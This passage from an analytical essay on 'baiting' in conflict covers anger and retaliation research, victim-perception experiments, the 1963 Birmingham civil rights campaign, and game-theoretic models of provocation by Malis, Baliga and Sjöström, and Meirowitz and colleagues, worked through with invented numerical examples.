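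Part of Cho's evidence comes from psychology. Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues began a national survey experiment within two weeks of the 11 September attacks and found that respondents they had made angrier gave lower estimates of future risks from terrorism. In Cho's own survey experiment, a foreign escalation that angered respondents substantially increased their support for escalating in return.

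Cho also examines two wars or near-wars over land of little value. In 1962, China and India fought over Himalayan territory so remote that India had not noticed China building a highway through it. In 1969, skirmishes on a strategically irrelevant river island led to nuclear threats between China and the Soviet Union. Something other than the land must have driven these crises, and provocation is a plausible cause. But a government may also fight for worthless land out of fear or to protect its reputation. Cho acknowledges that an outside observer can't easily tell whether a state that escalates was provoked, felt threatened, missed a signal or was belligerent from the start.

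### How outrage becomes policy

One person's anger usually fades, so it can affect a government's decisions only if something sustains it. Todd Hall's theory in *On Provocation* explains how this can happen. He distinguishes between the personal outrage of leaders, the popular outrage of the public, and the performative outrage that leaders display for effect. All three create strong but temporary pressure to retaliate quickly, and each can strengthen the others. According to Cho's account of the theory, the media can keep anger circulating long after an individual would have calmed down, and a leader who pretends to be angry may actually become angry. Hall adds that people with ulterior motives can amplify the outrage. A provocateur may therefore get help from politicians or newspapers in the target's country that want a fight for their own reasons.

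Hall's main evidence is France in 1870, which went to war after largely winning the dispute over the Spanish throne. Outrage explains that haste better than a calculation about the throne does, but this is only one case, and one in which outrage did end in war. Because Hall counts an act as a provocation only if it causes outrage, an insult that doesn't outrage its target can't count against his theory, and the theory can't predict which insults will cause outrage. The more recent *Outrage balancing* (2026), which draws on the Pacific War, tries to explain how anger causes aggressive policies. It argues that scholars have long recognised anger as a source of conflict without adequately explaining this link.

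### When targets hold back

A provocation can frighten people as well as anger them, and fear tends to make people avoid risks. Decades of research on American opinion have also found that casualties reduce support for military missions, and that the first few can reduce it sharply, as in Somalia in the 1990s. Dafoe and colleagues accept that coercion sometimes works, and say it remains unclear when harm makes a population resist rather than give in. They suggest, based on historical cases, that incidents are less provocative when they are private, unintended or not fatal, or when the offender apologises. Apologies helped to reduce tension after the Dogger Bank incident of 1904 and the *Panay* incident of 1937, but a provocateur who wants to be attacked has little reason to apologise.

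Leaders can also restrain themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. President Kennedy resisted pressure from his commanders to strike back and offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a deal that ended the crisis. Even people with a strong sense of honour can choose when to act on it. President Andrew Jackson was famous for his temper, but a friend said he knew "when to get into a passion and when not".

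Accountability may help explain such restraint. Cho cites an experiment in which angry people were less likely to act rashly if they expected to answer for their decisions. Leaders usually have to answer for a war, unlike members of the public who wanted it. But leaders may lose office if they ignore an angry public, so accountability can also push them towards escalation.

### What survey answers leave out

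Respondents in the East China Sea experiment earned a dollar for about five minutes' work. They had no advisers or intelligence reports, and their answers had no consequences. The experiment shows that an incident can make a public more willing to fight, but not that leaders would share the public's feelings or give in to them. Leaders may be more cautious because they know more, or more aggressive because their careers depend on looking strong.

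The survey also left out the central difficulty of baiting, because it didn't tell respondents that allies might blame the United States for escalating or that China might want a fight. One question asked them to describe China's behaviour, with options ranging from wanting to avoid force to bullying, but they couldn't answer that China wanted to be attacked. The results therefore can't show whether people who recognise baiting would still choose to escalate.

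The explanation based on anger may not apply to software agents, because it relies on how human emotions change attitudes to risk. A language model trained on human writing might reproduce human patterns of retaliation, and a program that learns by trial and error might retaliate if doing so earned it rewards in training. Either might also ignore an insult that would infuriate a person. Researchers can find out how an agent responds only by testing it.

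## How observers decide who started it and whom to support

After the target strikes, the provocateur still needs observers to blame the target. In a long conflict both sides have usually done something wrong, so the answer to "who started it?" depends partly on which event an observer treats as the beginning.

### Where the story begins

In a hypothetical border dispute, the northern state flies a drone over a southern outpost on Monday, and the garrison shoots it down on Tuesday. On Wednesday northern troops fire warning shots over the outpost. On Thursday the garrison fires back and wounds two of them, and on Friday northern artillery destroys the outpost. The northern government says it fired the warning shots because it had lost a drone, and shelled the outpost because the garrison had wounded its men. The southern government says the garrison shot down a drone that was spying on it,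 and later returned fire. Both accounts are true. An observer who starts on Thursday will probably blame the south, while one who starts on Monday will probably blame the north. The *look-back window* is how far back an observer looks before the first blow, and both parties have good reason to argue about it.

The two sides may also honestly disagree about who started it. In *Causal Chunking* (1987), Swann, Pelham and Roberts studied how people break a continuous interaction into pairs of cause and effect. Volunteers played world leaders discussing a possible nuclear strike, and the researchers later showed them some statements from the conversation. When people saw one of their own statements, they tended to remember what the other person had said to prompt it. When they saw one of the other person's statements, they tended to remember their own reply. Someone who remembers a quarrel this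 way will sincerely describe their own actions as responses to the other side.

Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, asked people to describe a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. As victims, they tended to call the other person's behaviour arbitrary or incomprehensible and to stress the lasting harm. As perpetrators, they gave understandable reasons and treated the matter as closed. The accounts may differ simply because they described different incidents, and people may have chosen worse ones when writing as victims.

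Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided this problem by having everyone retell the same story as either the victim or the perpetrator. In the story, a student broke a promise to help a roommate with coursework. The two groups distorted it about equally, in opposite directions, as Steven Pinker describes in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011).

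Baiting makes each party both a victim and a perpetrator, because the provocateur wrongs the target and the target then strikes the first blow. If the same pattern holds, the target will describe the blow as an understandable response to a long series of wrongs, while the provocateur will call it senseless and dismiss the provocation as a small matter that ended long ago. An innocent victim would also call the blow senseless, so observers can't tell a provocateur from an innocent victim by how sincere they sound.

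### Returning the same force

Each side may also misjudge how hard it is hitting. Shergill, Bays and colleagues, in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), tested six pairs of people who took turns pressing on each other's left index finger through a lever. A motor started each trial by pressing one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The researchers told each participant to return exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew what instructions the other had received. Over eight turns the force rose significantly in every pair, by an average of 3.2 newtons, or 38 per cent per turn.

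Shergill and colleagues ran a second test, with twelve people working alone, to find the cause. A motor pressed on each participant's left finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force. Participants consistently pressed too hard when they used their right finger directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts and discounts the sensations caused by a person's own movements, so a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves.

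Gilbert (2006) writes in *He who cast the first stone probably didn't* that each volunteer was convinced the other was escalating. That is a reasonable guess, but the published paper on the experiment reports only the forces and doesn't mention asking participants what they thought of each other.

The escalation also has a limit. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, began their trials with forces of 2 to 10 newtons. They first found that people working alone returned too much force when the original was below about 2 newtons, and too little when it was above. As this predicts, exchanges between sixteen pairs separated by a curtain settled at a steady level instead of escalating indefinitely. In another fifteen pairs, who sat face to face, 22 of the 30 people returned much less force than they had received, and the force quickly died away.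 The researchers don't know why, but suggest that eye contact or physical closeness may have contributed.

These experiments show that an exchange can escalate even when both sides are trying to keep it level, at least when it starts gently. An observer therefore shouldn't infer from rising violence alone that one side was baiting the other. But neither experiment shows that governments misjudge artillery fire for the same reason that people misjudge force on a fingertip.

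### The moral credit of victims

Observers also judge the parties' character, and being wronged can improve a person's reputation. Jordan and Kouchaki (2021), in *Virtuous victims*, ran 17 experiments with 9,676 participants, nearly all of them online. In the basic design, everyone read the same description of a person's behaviour, but only half read that someone then wronged them. In one story, a student called Sarah studies with classmates at home, and in the victim version a classmate later breaks in and steals her iPad. Readers rated how moral and trustworthy Sarah was on scales from 1 to 9.

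Across six such stories, victims scored about half a point higher on both scales than non-victims who behaved identically. Victims scored significantly higher on morality in five of the six. The exception was a story about a man who continued his sexual advances after a woman asked him to stop, although a story about rape produced the largest increase, about one point.

The increase also depended on who told the story. When the victim told it to a friend in the first person, the increase appeared for a stolen advertising idea but not for the stolen iPad. Jordan and Kouchaki suggest that people may have doubted the iPad's owner because she hadn't seen the theft. A provocateur may therefore benefit more from a journalist's report of the attack than from its own complaints. *Modest victims*, a paper based on a mathematical model and five studies, is consistent with this, finding that people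 see moral virtue in victims who choose not to publicize what happened to them.

Jordan and Kouchaki think people admire victims because this motivates them to help the victim and punish the wrongdoer, which their communities usually reward. To test this, they asked 801 people to imagine working at an advertising agency. Some imagined having publicly criticised its group brainstorming system for letting colleagues steal ideas, and others imagined having defended it. The critics gave extra moral credit to the victim of a stolen idea, but the defenders did not. An ally that would suffer by helping the provocateur might similarly withhold its sympathy, although nobody in the experiment had a real interest at stake.

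In another experiment, learning that a victim was generous and kind raised people's willingness to help her by 3 points on a nine-point scale, but raised their willingness to punish the thief by only about half a point. The effect on punishment is more relevant to baiting, because a provocateur usually wants observers to act against the target or to let the provocateur do so. None of the victims in these experiments had provoked the wrongdoer, so the results can't show how much support observers would give a provocateur.

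### Looking like a good victim

*Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities* (Ok et al., 2020) argues that people get the most help if they appear to be both victims and morally good. Three experiments tested this, with mixed results.

In the first study, 235 people read about a man whom a stranger had shot and paralysed. Depending on the version, he had been volunteering at a charity softball game, walking past a grocery store, or visiting a strip club that he often went to. Participants said how much of a spare $100 they would give towards his rehabilitation. The average was $23.89 for the volunteer, $23.38 for the man at the grocery store and $9.46 for the man at the strip club. Participants therefore offered less to a victim who looked bad, but no more to one who looked good than to the man at the grocery store.

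In the second experiment, 377 people read an appeal for money from a student who wanted to become a hairstylist. Mentioning her volunteer work raised their willingness to donate from 2.45 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. When she also described growing up with an addicted mother and being in an abusive relationship, mentioning the volunteer work made no significant difference. The third experiment supports the theory best. Participants thought of someone they knew who had suffered disadvantages, and said they would give $41.27 if they considered that person highly moral, $29.51 if the instructions didn't mention morality, and $5.69 if they considered the person immoral. All the donations were hypothetical.

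The clearest lesson from these results is that a provoking act that seems cruel or deceitful may lose the provocateur more support than the opponent's attack gains them. This is one reason to choose lawful patrols or peaceful marches as bait.

Ok and colleagues also report that people with manipulative, narcissistic or callous personalities more often present themselves as virtuous victims. British studies found a similar link, but PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to virtuous victim signaling and exploitation of accusations* notes that these studies relied on self-reports. Such correlations can't show that a particular victim is lying, and Ok and colleagues say that many claims of victimhood are true. Faking an injury is also closer to a false flag than to baiting.

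### When observers turn against victims

Older research found that observers can think less of victims instead of giving them moral credit. In 1966 Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons had students watch a woman who appeared to be receiving painful electric shocks. Students who expected her suffering to continue thought less of her than those who could end it. Lerner attributed this to a wish to believe in a just world, where people get what they deserve. Rawlings, Hasenour and colleagues suggest in *Are Victims Virtuous or Vilified?* that changes in society since then may have weakened this tendency.

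Both findings can be right, because judging someone's character is different from judging what they contributed to an event. An observer may think that a victim is a good person who behaved foolishly. Niemi and Young (2016) found that people blamed victims less when the wording of a story drew attention to the perpetrator. They also found that people who highly valued loyalty, obedience and purity were more likely to blame victims. The same incident can therefore win support from one audience but not another. Gray and Kubin, in *Victimhood*, also write that liberals and conservatives often disagree about who the victims are.

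### When observers know about the provocation

People usually judge a blow less harshly if they know it was provoked, and many legal systems do the same. Kane, Joseph and Tedeschi (1976) found that observers thought a person who gave electric shocks in a laboratory was less aggressive if the shocks were retaliation for other shocks than if they were unprovoked.

Observers in one experiment with real money were less than half as likely to punish a player for keeping their money if the other player had done the same. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or keep their money. A third player, who had nothing to gain, could then pay to fine them. About 46 per cent of third players fined someone who had kept the money while the other player cooperated, but only about 21 per cent did so when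 both had kept it.

This is only a rough estimate for baiting. The players moved at the same time, so neither was reacting to the other, and third players may have been lenient because both players ended up equally well off. The experiment also lacked the defining feature of baiting, which is that one party wants the other to behave badly. Observers who learn that a party wanted to be struck may be angrier with it than they would be over an ordinary insult. But even when both players were at fault, about a fifth of third players fined them, so a target can't expect to be cleared completely by proving it was provoked.

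A provocateur has good reason to hide what it did, but the organisers of one of the most successful provocations on record acted in public, and much of the country watched the whole campaign.

### Birmingham, 1963

In 1963 Birmingham, Alabama, was one of the most strictly segregated cities in the United States. Its laws separated black and white customers in restaurants, and racists had bombed black homes and churches for years without punishment. In April the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation led by Martin Luther King Jr., joined local campaigners in sit-ins, marches and boycotts. The Conference's executive director, Wyatt Tee Walker, called the plan Project C, for "confrontation".

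King's previous large campaign, in Albany, Georgia, had ended without winning desegregation, partly because the police did not take the bait. The police chief, Laurie Pritchett, told his officers to avoid violence in public. They arrested the marchers calmly and spread them among nearby jails, so newspapers had little brutality to report.

Eugene "Bull" Connor, who controlled the Birmingham police, was much less restrained. Walker later said the organisers had expected Connor to do something that would help their movement. But they had delayed the campaign until after a mayoral election on 2 April so that it wouldn't win Connor votes. He lost, but kept control of the police during a legal dispute over the handover. The organisers seem to have planned to exploit Connor's temper if he stayed, but they did not try to keep him in office.

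During April the police mostly made arrests, and the campaign ran short of volunteers. On 2 May more than a thousand schoolchildren marched, and the police arrested hundreds of them. The next day Connor ordered firemen to turn high-pressure hoses on the marchers and brought out police dogs. Photographs of the scene appeared around the world. A week later the campaigners announced an agreement with local business leaders to desegregate lunch counters and hire more black workers. In June President Kennedy proposed the law that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

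In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 4 per cent before the campaign to about half later that year. Yet in the same period, around 60 per cent told Gallup that mass demonstrations were more likely to hurt the cause of racial equality than help it. Observers may therefore dislike what a provocateur does and still come to oppose the target.

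King described the strategy openly in *Behind the Selma March* (1965), an article about a later campaign. Nonviolent demonstrators exercise their rights in the streets, racists attack them, decent Americans demand action, and the government responds with new laws. These four stages closely match the four steps of baiting. In *Protest at Selma* (1978), the historian David Garrow argues that King had moved from trying to persuade his opponents to a strategy close to nonviolent provocation.

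We can't tell from Birmingham how much the photographs mattered on their own. Black residents rioted on the night of 11 May, after bombs exploded at King's brother's house and at the motel where King had been staying, and the Kennedy administration feared that such violence would spread. That fear, as well as sympathy for the marchers, may have pushed it towards new laws.

### Wasow's study of protest and public opinion

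Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) looked for the same pattern in black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, comparing them with newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and voting. Nonviolent protests, particularly those that police or vigilantes attacked, were followed by more attention to civil rights. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern moved towards crime and riots. In both cases, public concern turned against the side that had visibly started the violence.

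Wasow also estimated that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. In 1968, violent protests probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. Wasow concluded that this shift probably gave Richard Nixon the presidency.

The effect of riots on voting is hard to measure because places where people riot may already differ from other places in ways that affect how their neighbours vote. To address this for 1968, Wasow used the weather. Riots broke out in many cities after King's assassination on 4 April, but fewer people riot in the rain. If rain that week affected the November vote only by preventing riots, then comparing wet and dry places shows the effect of the riots.

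Critics of this method doubt that condition holds. Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* lists 194 variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might be another way for rain to affect the outcome under study. Rain also falls over whole regions, so hundreds of counties may provide only a few independent comparisons. If the wet regions were already moving towards one party for other reasons, researchers could mistake that trend for an effect of the riots. The claim about Nixon's victory is also uncertain because Wasow's estimate for 1968 has a wide range.

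Violent protest doesn't always move opinion in the same direction. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that support for spending on public schools rose among both black and white voters in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. This was a single city in a different period, but it suggests that some observers take a riot as evidence of a grievance.

Wasow's weather comparison doesn't test his finding on repression, which is the part of the study closest to baiting. Police chose which protests to attack, and campaigners chose cities partly because of their police. Protests that drew repression may also have been larger or better organised, which would have attracted reporters anyway. The evidence fits the view that nonviolent protesters gain when police attack them, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from the attack.

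### Exposing an injustice and manufacturing an attack

During the Birmingham campaign, eight white clergymen published a statement criticising the demonstrations as likely to incite hatred and violence. King answered in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that this was like blaming a robbed man because his money had tempted the robber. He wrote that the protesters had not created the tension but only brought "to the surface the hidden tension that is already alive".

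If the organisers chose their tactics partly because they expected Connor to attack, the Birmingham campaign was baiting. It still differs morally from the incidents that American officials considered manufacturing in 1964, because segregation and the violence that enforced it existed before the campaign and would have continued without it. Connor's dogs and hoses showed the rest of the country how the city normally treated black residents who challenged segregation. Officials who send a patrol to draw fire create a danger that would not otherwise have existed, then present it as evidence of the target's aggression.

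Another way to judge a provocation is to ask whether observers would still side with the provoker if they knew all the facts. An observer who knew everything about Project C could still reasonably conclude that Birmingham was unjust. Disclosing the coastal raids would have weakened the case for retaliation in the Gulf of Tonkin, which helps explain why the administration hid them. Openness alone doesn't make a provocation just, since a government could openly taunt a weaker neighbour into attacking. But a provocation that depends on hiding the facts probably gives observers a false idea of the target.

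It also matters who gets hurt. The adults who marched in Birmingham had volunteered and trained to take blows without hitting back. The decision to let children march is harder to defend. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, warned that the risk of an injured or dead child was too great, and Malcolm X said that real men don't put their children on the firing line. King's supporters replied that segregation was already harming those children every day. That argument justifies accepting some risk, but it doesn't settle whether a child can properly agree to face police dogs.

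Any provocateur can claim to be exposing its opponent's true nature. An insurgent who draws an army into shelling a village may say the army has shown what it always was. To judge such a claim, observers need evidence from before the provocation, such as Birmingham's segregation laws and unpunished bombings. The reaction alone isn't enough, because a person who lashes out after an hour of taunts may never have hit anyone before.

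## When provocation pays: models with a third party

Whether a provocateur gains from baiting depends mainly on how likely the target is to strike and how likely observers are to discover the provocation. In a constructed example, peace is worth 0 to the provocateur, a war with outside support is worth S = 3, and a war without it is worth U = −4. Provoking subtracts c = 1 from these values, whether or not the target reacts. The target retaliates with probability q. If it does, observers detect the provocation with probability d and then refuse support.

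On average, provoking is better than peace when

q[(1 − d)S + dU] > c.

The expression in square brackets is the average value of the war once the target has struck. With these numbers it equals 3 − 7d, because detection turns a gain of 3 into a loss of 4. Multiplying by q allows for the chance that the target does nothing. Solving for d gives the highest risk of detection that a provocateur can afford:

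d < (S − c/q) / (S − U).

If the target takes the bait with probability q = 0.7, the limit on the chance of detection is (3 − 1.43)/7, or about 0.22. A provocateur that expects observers to detect the provocation more often than that should keep the peace. A target that always strikes raises the limit only to 0.29. Detection matters this much because the provocateur learns of it only after entering a war that is too damaging to fight alone.

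If observers never detect the provocation, d = 0 and the condition becomes 3q > 1, so provoking is never worthwhile when q is below one third. A target that usually holds back can therefore defeat baiting even if it convinces no one that it was provoked.

If a government would have sent a patrol anyway, the cost c of using it as bait is zero. The target's temper then no longer affects whether baiting is worthwhile, and the limit on detection rises to 3/7, or about 0.43. This helps explain why so many suspected provocations also had another purpose.

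The provocateur also chooses how hard to provoke, and a harsher act is both more likely to draw a reaction and easier to detect. With some more invented numbers:

| Provoking act | Target strikes (q) | Observers detect it (d) | Average gain over peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Severe | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.19 |

The moderate act is best here. The severe one draws a reaction most reliably and still leaves the provocateur worse off than peace would.

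This example treats q and d as fixed, even though the target and the observers also make choices. A fuller model has to explain why a sensible target would strike and why sensible observers would then help the provocateur.

### Malis's model of two leaders and a domestic actor

Malis offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anger or honour. His working model, which he presented in October 2025, has a leader who may want a war, a domestic actor whose support she needs, and a foreign leader. They move in this order:

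1. The leader and the foreign leader each learn privately how willing they are to fight. Malis calls this willingness θ.
2. The leader sends the foreign leader a private message, which is either provocative or reassuring and costs nothing to send.
3. The foreign leader decides whether to mobilise.
4. The domestic actor decides whether to mobilise in support of the leader.
5. The two leaders decide simultaneously whether to attack.

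Peace is worth 0 to everyone. A leader who fights receives θ − κ, where κ is the basic cost of war. Mobilising beforehand reduces that cost by δ. A side that attacks an opponent who doesn't fight back gains an extra α, and the opponent loses λ. The domestic actor dislikes war more than the leader does and receives only a small share of δ.

Malis assumes that λ > κ > δ > α > 0. Because λ is larger than κ, the domestic actor would rather fight than submit to an attack. Because κ is larger than δ, it still prefers peace to a war it has prepared for. Because δ is larger than α, preparation is worth more than surprise. He also assumes that even the most peaceful leader will fight back.

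In the resulting equilibrium, each leader's behaviour changes at two cut-off values of θ:

| Player | Willingness to fight | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful leader | Below κ − δ | Reassures, and fights only if the foreign leader mobilises |
| Conditional leader | Between κ − δ and κ − α | Provokes, but fights only with domestic support |
| Determined leader | Above κ − α | Provokes, and fights regardless |
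| Dovish foreign leader | Below a lower cut-off | Never mobilises, and fights only if the domestic actor mobilises |
| Moderate foreign leader | Between the lower cut-off and κ − δ | Mobilises and fights only after a provocative message |
| Hawkish foreign leader | Above κ − δ | Always mobilises and fights |

The domestic actor mobilises if and only if the foreign leader does. The leader's cut-offs follow from the payoffs. She is indifferent between peace and a war with domestic support at κ − δ, and between peace and a surprise attack without support at κ − α.

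### Why a costless message can provoke

In Malis's model, a provocative message carries information even though any leader could send one without giving anything up. A peaceful leader won't want to send it, because it might start a war she doesn't want. The foreign leader can therefore infer that a leader who provokes him is either conditional or determined, though he can't tell which.

In an invented example, λ = 10, κ = 6, δ = 4 and α = 1. Half of all leaders are peaceful, 35 per cent are conditional and 15 per cent are determined. The foreign leader is a moderate with θ = 0, so he loses 2 in a war for which he has mobilised.

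Without any message, he faces a 15 per cent chance of a surprise attack in which he would lose 10, an average loss of 1.5. Mobilising would lead to war and a loss of 2, so he waits. Peaceful leaders don't send provocative messages, so the chance of a surprise attack doubles to 30 per cent once he receives one. Waiting would now mean an average loss of 3, so he mobilises, even though he knows that the leader may be bluffing and that his mobilisation will win her the domestic support she wants.

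A determined leader also prefers provoking the foreign leader to attacking him by surprise. A surprise attack would gain her α but lose her the domestic support, which is worth δ. She provokes him because the model assumes that δ is larger than α. If α were larger, she would keep quiet and strike first.

### How both leaders can gain

Malis calls this "collusion among adversaries". In the same invented example, the domestic actor receives a fifth of δ, a conditional leader has θ = 3, and a determined leader has θ = 6. The table shows what the leader, the foreign leader and the domestic actor receive, in that order.

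| Type of leader | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful (50%) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Conditional (35%) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −2, −5.2 |
| Determined (15%) | 1, −10, −5 | 4, −2, −5.2 |

Messages leave the peaceful leader no worse off and help the other two. The foreign leader loses when a bluff draws him into an avoidable war, but he gains more by being ready for the determined leader, so his average loss falls from 1.5 to 1. The domestic actor's average loss rises from 0.75 to 2.6. The two leaders can produce this result without a secret agreement, because each responds to the other's incentives.

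The domestic actor also understands that the foreign leader probably mobilised because of a provocation. But once he has mobilised he is going to attack, and supporting its own leader then means a loss of 5.2 for the domestic actor instead of 6. Who caused the crisis no longer affects that choice. In Malis's model, a public message therefore works at least as well as a private one, and sometimes better, because hearing it makes the domestic actor more certain that war is coming.

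Messages can also make war less likely. A foreign leader who is slightly more willing to fight, with θ = 1, would mobilise if he heard nothing. A credible reassurance stops him, and he receives one whenever the other leader is peaceful. With messages, the domestic actor loses 2.6 on average instead of 5.2. Malis finds that if types are uniformly distributed, messages make peace more likely. His October slides list the other welfare results as still to come, so he hasn't yet shown that provocation harms the domestic actor overall.

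In Malis's earlier version, from March 2025, the domestic actor instead decides whether to keep the leader in office. Voters prefer a hawkish leader if conflict is coming and a dovish one if it isn't. A hawk may therefore lose her job if her foreign opponent stays quiet, which gives her a reason to provoke him even if she expects to gain nothing from the war itself.

The model fits baiting only loosely. The foreign leader's first visible move is to mobilise, and the leaders then attack simultaneously, so mobilisation has to be treated as the first strike. This reading is possible because Malis's March slides list a first strike as one possible meaning of mobilisation. The failed South Korean provocation of 2024 fits the model better, because the public saw no outside threat and overwhelmingly rejected President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law.

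### When an outsider sends the message

Sometimes the provocateur is a third party rather than a leader. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an extremist sends a public message before two decision-makers, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to act as hawks or doves. The extremist knows how A feels about fighting but not how B does. He wants A to be a hawk and B to be a dove, and everyone knows this.

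Suppose a decision-maker expects the other to act as a hawk with probability p. The advantage of choosing to be a hawk is then

g − h + (v − g)p,

where g is the gain from being a hawk against a dove, v is the loss from being a dove against a hawk, and h is the decision-maker's private cost of being a hawk. (These letters replace the paper's own, some of which already have other meanings here.) If v is larger than g, each becomes more willing to be a hawk as the other becomes more hawkish. Economists call such actions *strategic complements*. People whose h is below g always act as hawks, people whose h is above v always act as doves, and those in between copy what they expect the other to do.

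The extremist doesn't want B to be a hawk, and his message makes that more likely, so he sends it only when it will turn A from a dove into a hawk. B knows this, so B takes the message as proof that A is about to act as a hawk and does the same unless h is above v. A expects this reaction and becomes a hawk in self-defence. The message gives A no new information about either decision-maker's preferences and matters to A only because B will react to it.

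In another example with invented numbers, g = 2, v = 6, and each decision-maker's h is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Without an extremist, each acts as a hawk if h is below 3.3, and both do 11 per cent of the time. An extremist provokes when A's h is between about 3.4 and 4.4, which happens in a tenth of cases, and B then acts as a hawk with probability 0.6. Overall, the extremist's presence raises the chance that both act as hawks from 11 to 18 per cent and lowers the chance that both act as doves from 44 to 36 per cent.

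Part of this damage occurs when the extremist says nothing. B infers from his silence that A isn't one of the waverers he would have provoked. Some of those waverers would have been doves, so B becomes slightly more suspicious and acts as a hawk 35 per cent of the time instead of 33. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Because B is more hawkish, even A's most hawkish types would prefer that there were no extremist. The extremist gains only if A needed provoking, and otherwise he just makes B more likely to act as a hawk.

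The results change if g is larger than v. Exploiting a dove then matters more than avoiding being caught by a hawk, so a decision-maker becomes less willing to be a hawk when the other is likely to be one. Hawkish actions are then *strategic substitutes*. A hawkish extremist can't influence anyone in this case, because a message that made B more hawkish would make A back down, which is the opposite of what he wants. A pacifist can have influence by holding a peace rally that shows A is ready to back down. The rally makes B more hawkish and A more dovish, which leaves A worse off and B better off.

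Much therefore depends on whether toughness makes an opponent retreat or retaliate, and governments often don't know which to expect. Baliga and Sjöström note that people disagreed throughout the Cold War about how the Soviet Union would respond. Research they cite on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict suggests that the two sides may react differently. In that research, Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. In the model, a small chance that B will back down makes provocation more tempting, but a large chance stops it from working.

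### Why the two sides don't just ignore him

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorism can always be defeated because its victims can refuse to respond as the terrorists want. Baliga and Sjöström give three reasons why this is difficult. First, A may suspect that B's proposal to stay calm is a trick by a hawk. Second, each side wants the other to be a dove, whatever it plans to do itself, so an appeal for calm reveals nothing about that side's intentions. Third, a leader who stays calm may look weak at home. They add a political reward for responding aggressively and find that if the reward is large enough, and some technical conditions hold, no equilibrium remains in which both sides ignore the provocation.

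Baliga and Sjöström's main example is India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants they describe as sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency, attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to face India. After the Mumbai attacks of 2008, Indian officials distinguished between the ISI and Pakistan's civilian government, which they believed was not involved. Tension still rose, as the model predicts, because a provocation can work even when everyone knows a third party is behind it. Baliga and Sjöström call such attacks moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, since an extremist has no need to provoke leaders who already want to fight.

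This extremist doesn't want B to hit him, and nobody in the model judges who started the conflict. The model explains how a provocation can make a target escalate, but not how the provocateur gains from the way observers judge the escalation.

### What a promise of help changes

Observers can also influence a conflict before it begins. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, examine how the prospect of outside help affects decisions to arm, bargain and fight. In their model, a challenger such as a rebel group secretly decides whether to buy weapons. The government then offers it a share of a disputed prize, and the challenger accepts or fights. Arming makes the challenger more likely to win a war, but it also makes the war more destructive.

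The challenger has to be unpredictable. If it always armed, the government would always make a generous offer, and the challenger could get it without buying weapons. If it never armed, the government would offer little, which would make weapons worth buying. In equilibrium, the challenger arms some of the time, the government sometimes makes a low offer, and war breaks out when the government makes a low offer to an armed challenger.

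Suppose the prize is worth 1 and weapons cost 0.05. An armed challenger wins 45 per cent of the time in a war that leaves 0.6 of the prize intact, while an unarmed one wins 20 per cent of the time in a war that leaves 0.8. With these invented numbers, the paper's formulas imply that the challenger arms 22 per cent of the time and the risk of war is 9.8 per cent. Suppose outsiders then promise reconstruction aid that raises the surviving share to 0.7 if the challenger is armed and 0.9 if it is not. This makes war less frightening. The challenger arms 31 per cent of the time, and the risk of war rises to 11.5 per cent.

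Other kinds of help reduce the risk of war. If outsiders send advisers who are useful only to a well-armed force and raise its chance of winning to 49 per cent, the challenger arms more often, but the government makes low offers less often and the risk of war falls to 9.4 per cent. In the original example, inspections that reveal the challenger's weapons a fifth of the time reduce the risk to 5.5 per cent. Making weapons more expensive increases the risk of war, unless they become too expensive to be worth buying.

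Meirowitz and colleagues don't model a provoking act, and they treat outside help as a change in payoffs instead of someone's decision, so their results concern baiting only indirectly. In the payoff condition, an ally that promises help whatever the circumstances raises U, because the provocateur can expect some support even if the ally discovers the provocation. If U rises from −4 to 1, the limit on detection rises from 0.22 to 0.79.

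Scholars disagree about how often this happens. According to Meirowitz and colleagues, Alan Kuperman argued that the expectation of Western intervention did much to escalate tensions in the former Yugoslavia, while Rupen Cetinyan replied that intervention should mainly change the terms of a settlement rather than the chance of war. Meirowitz and colleagues also cite Brett Benson's observation that many alliance treaties seem deliberately ambiguous, which gives a junior partner less reason to provoke a conflict and call on its ally.

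### How a bystander reads the first attack

An observer with no treaty to honour may still worry that it will be attacked next. Che, Huang and Lim (2026) model this divide-and-conquer problem in *First They Came for the Others*. An attacker strikes one victim, and a bystander must decide whether to help the victim resist. The two can resist effectively together, but the victim is better off surrendering than fighting alone. The bystander doesn't know whether the attacker has a special interest in the first victim or plans to conquer both.

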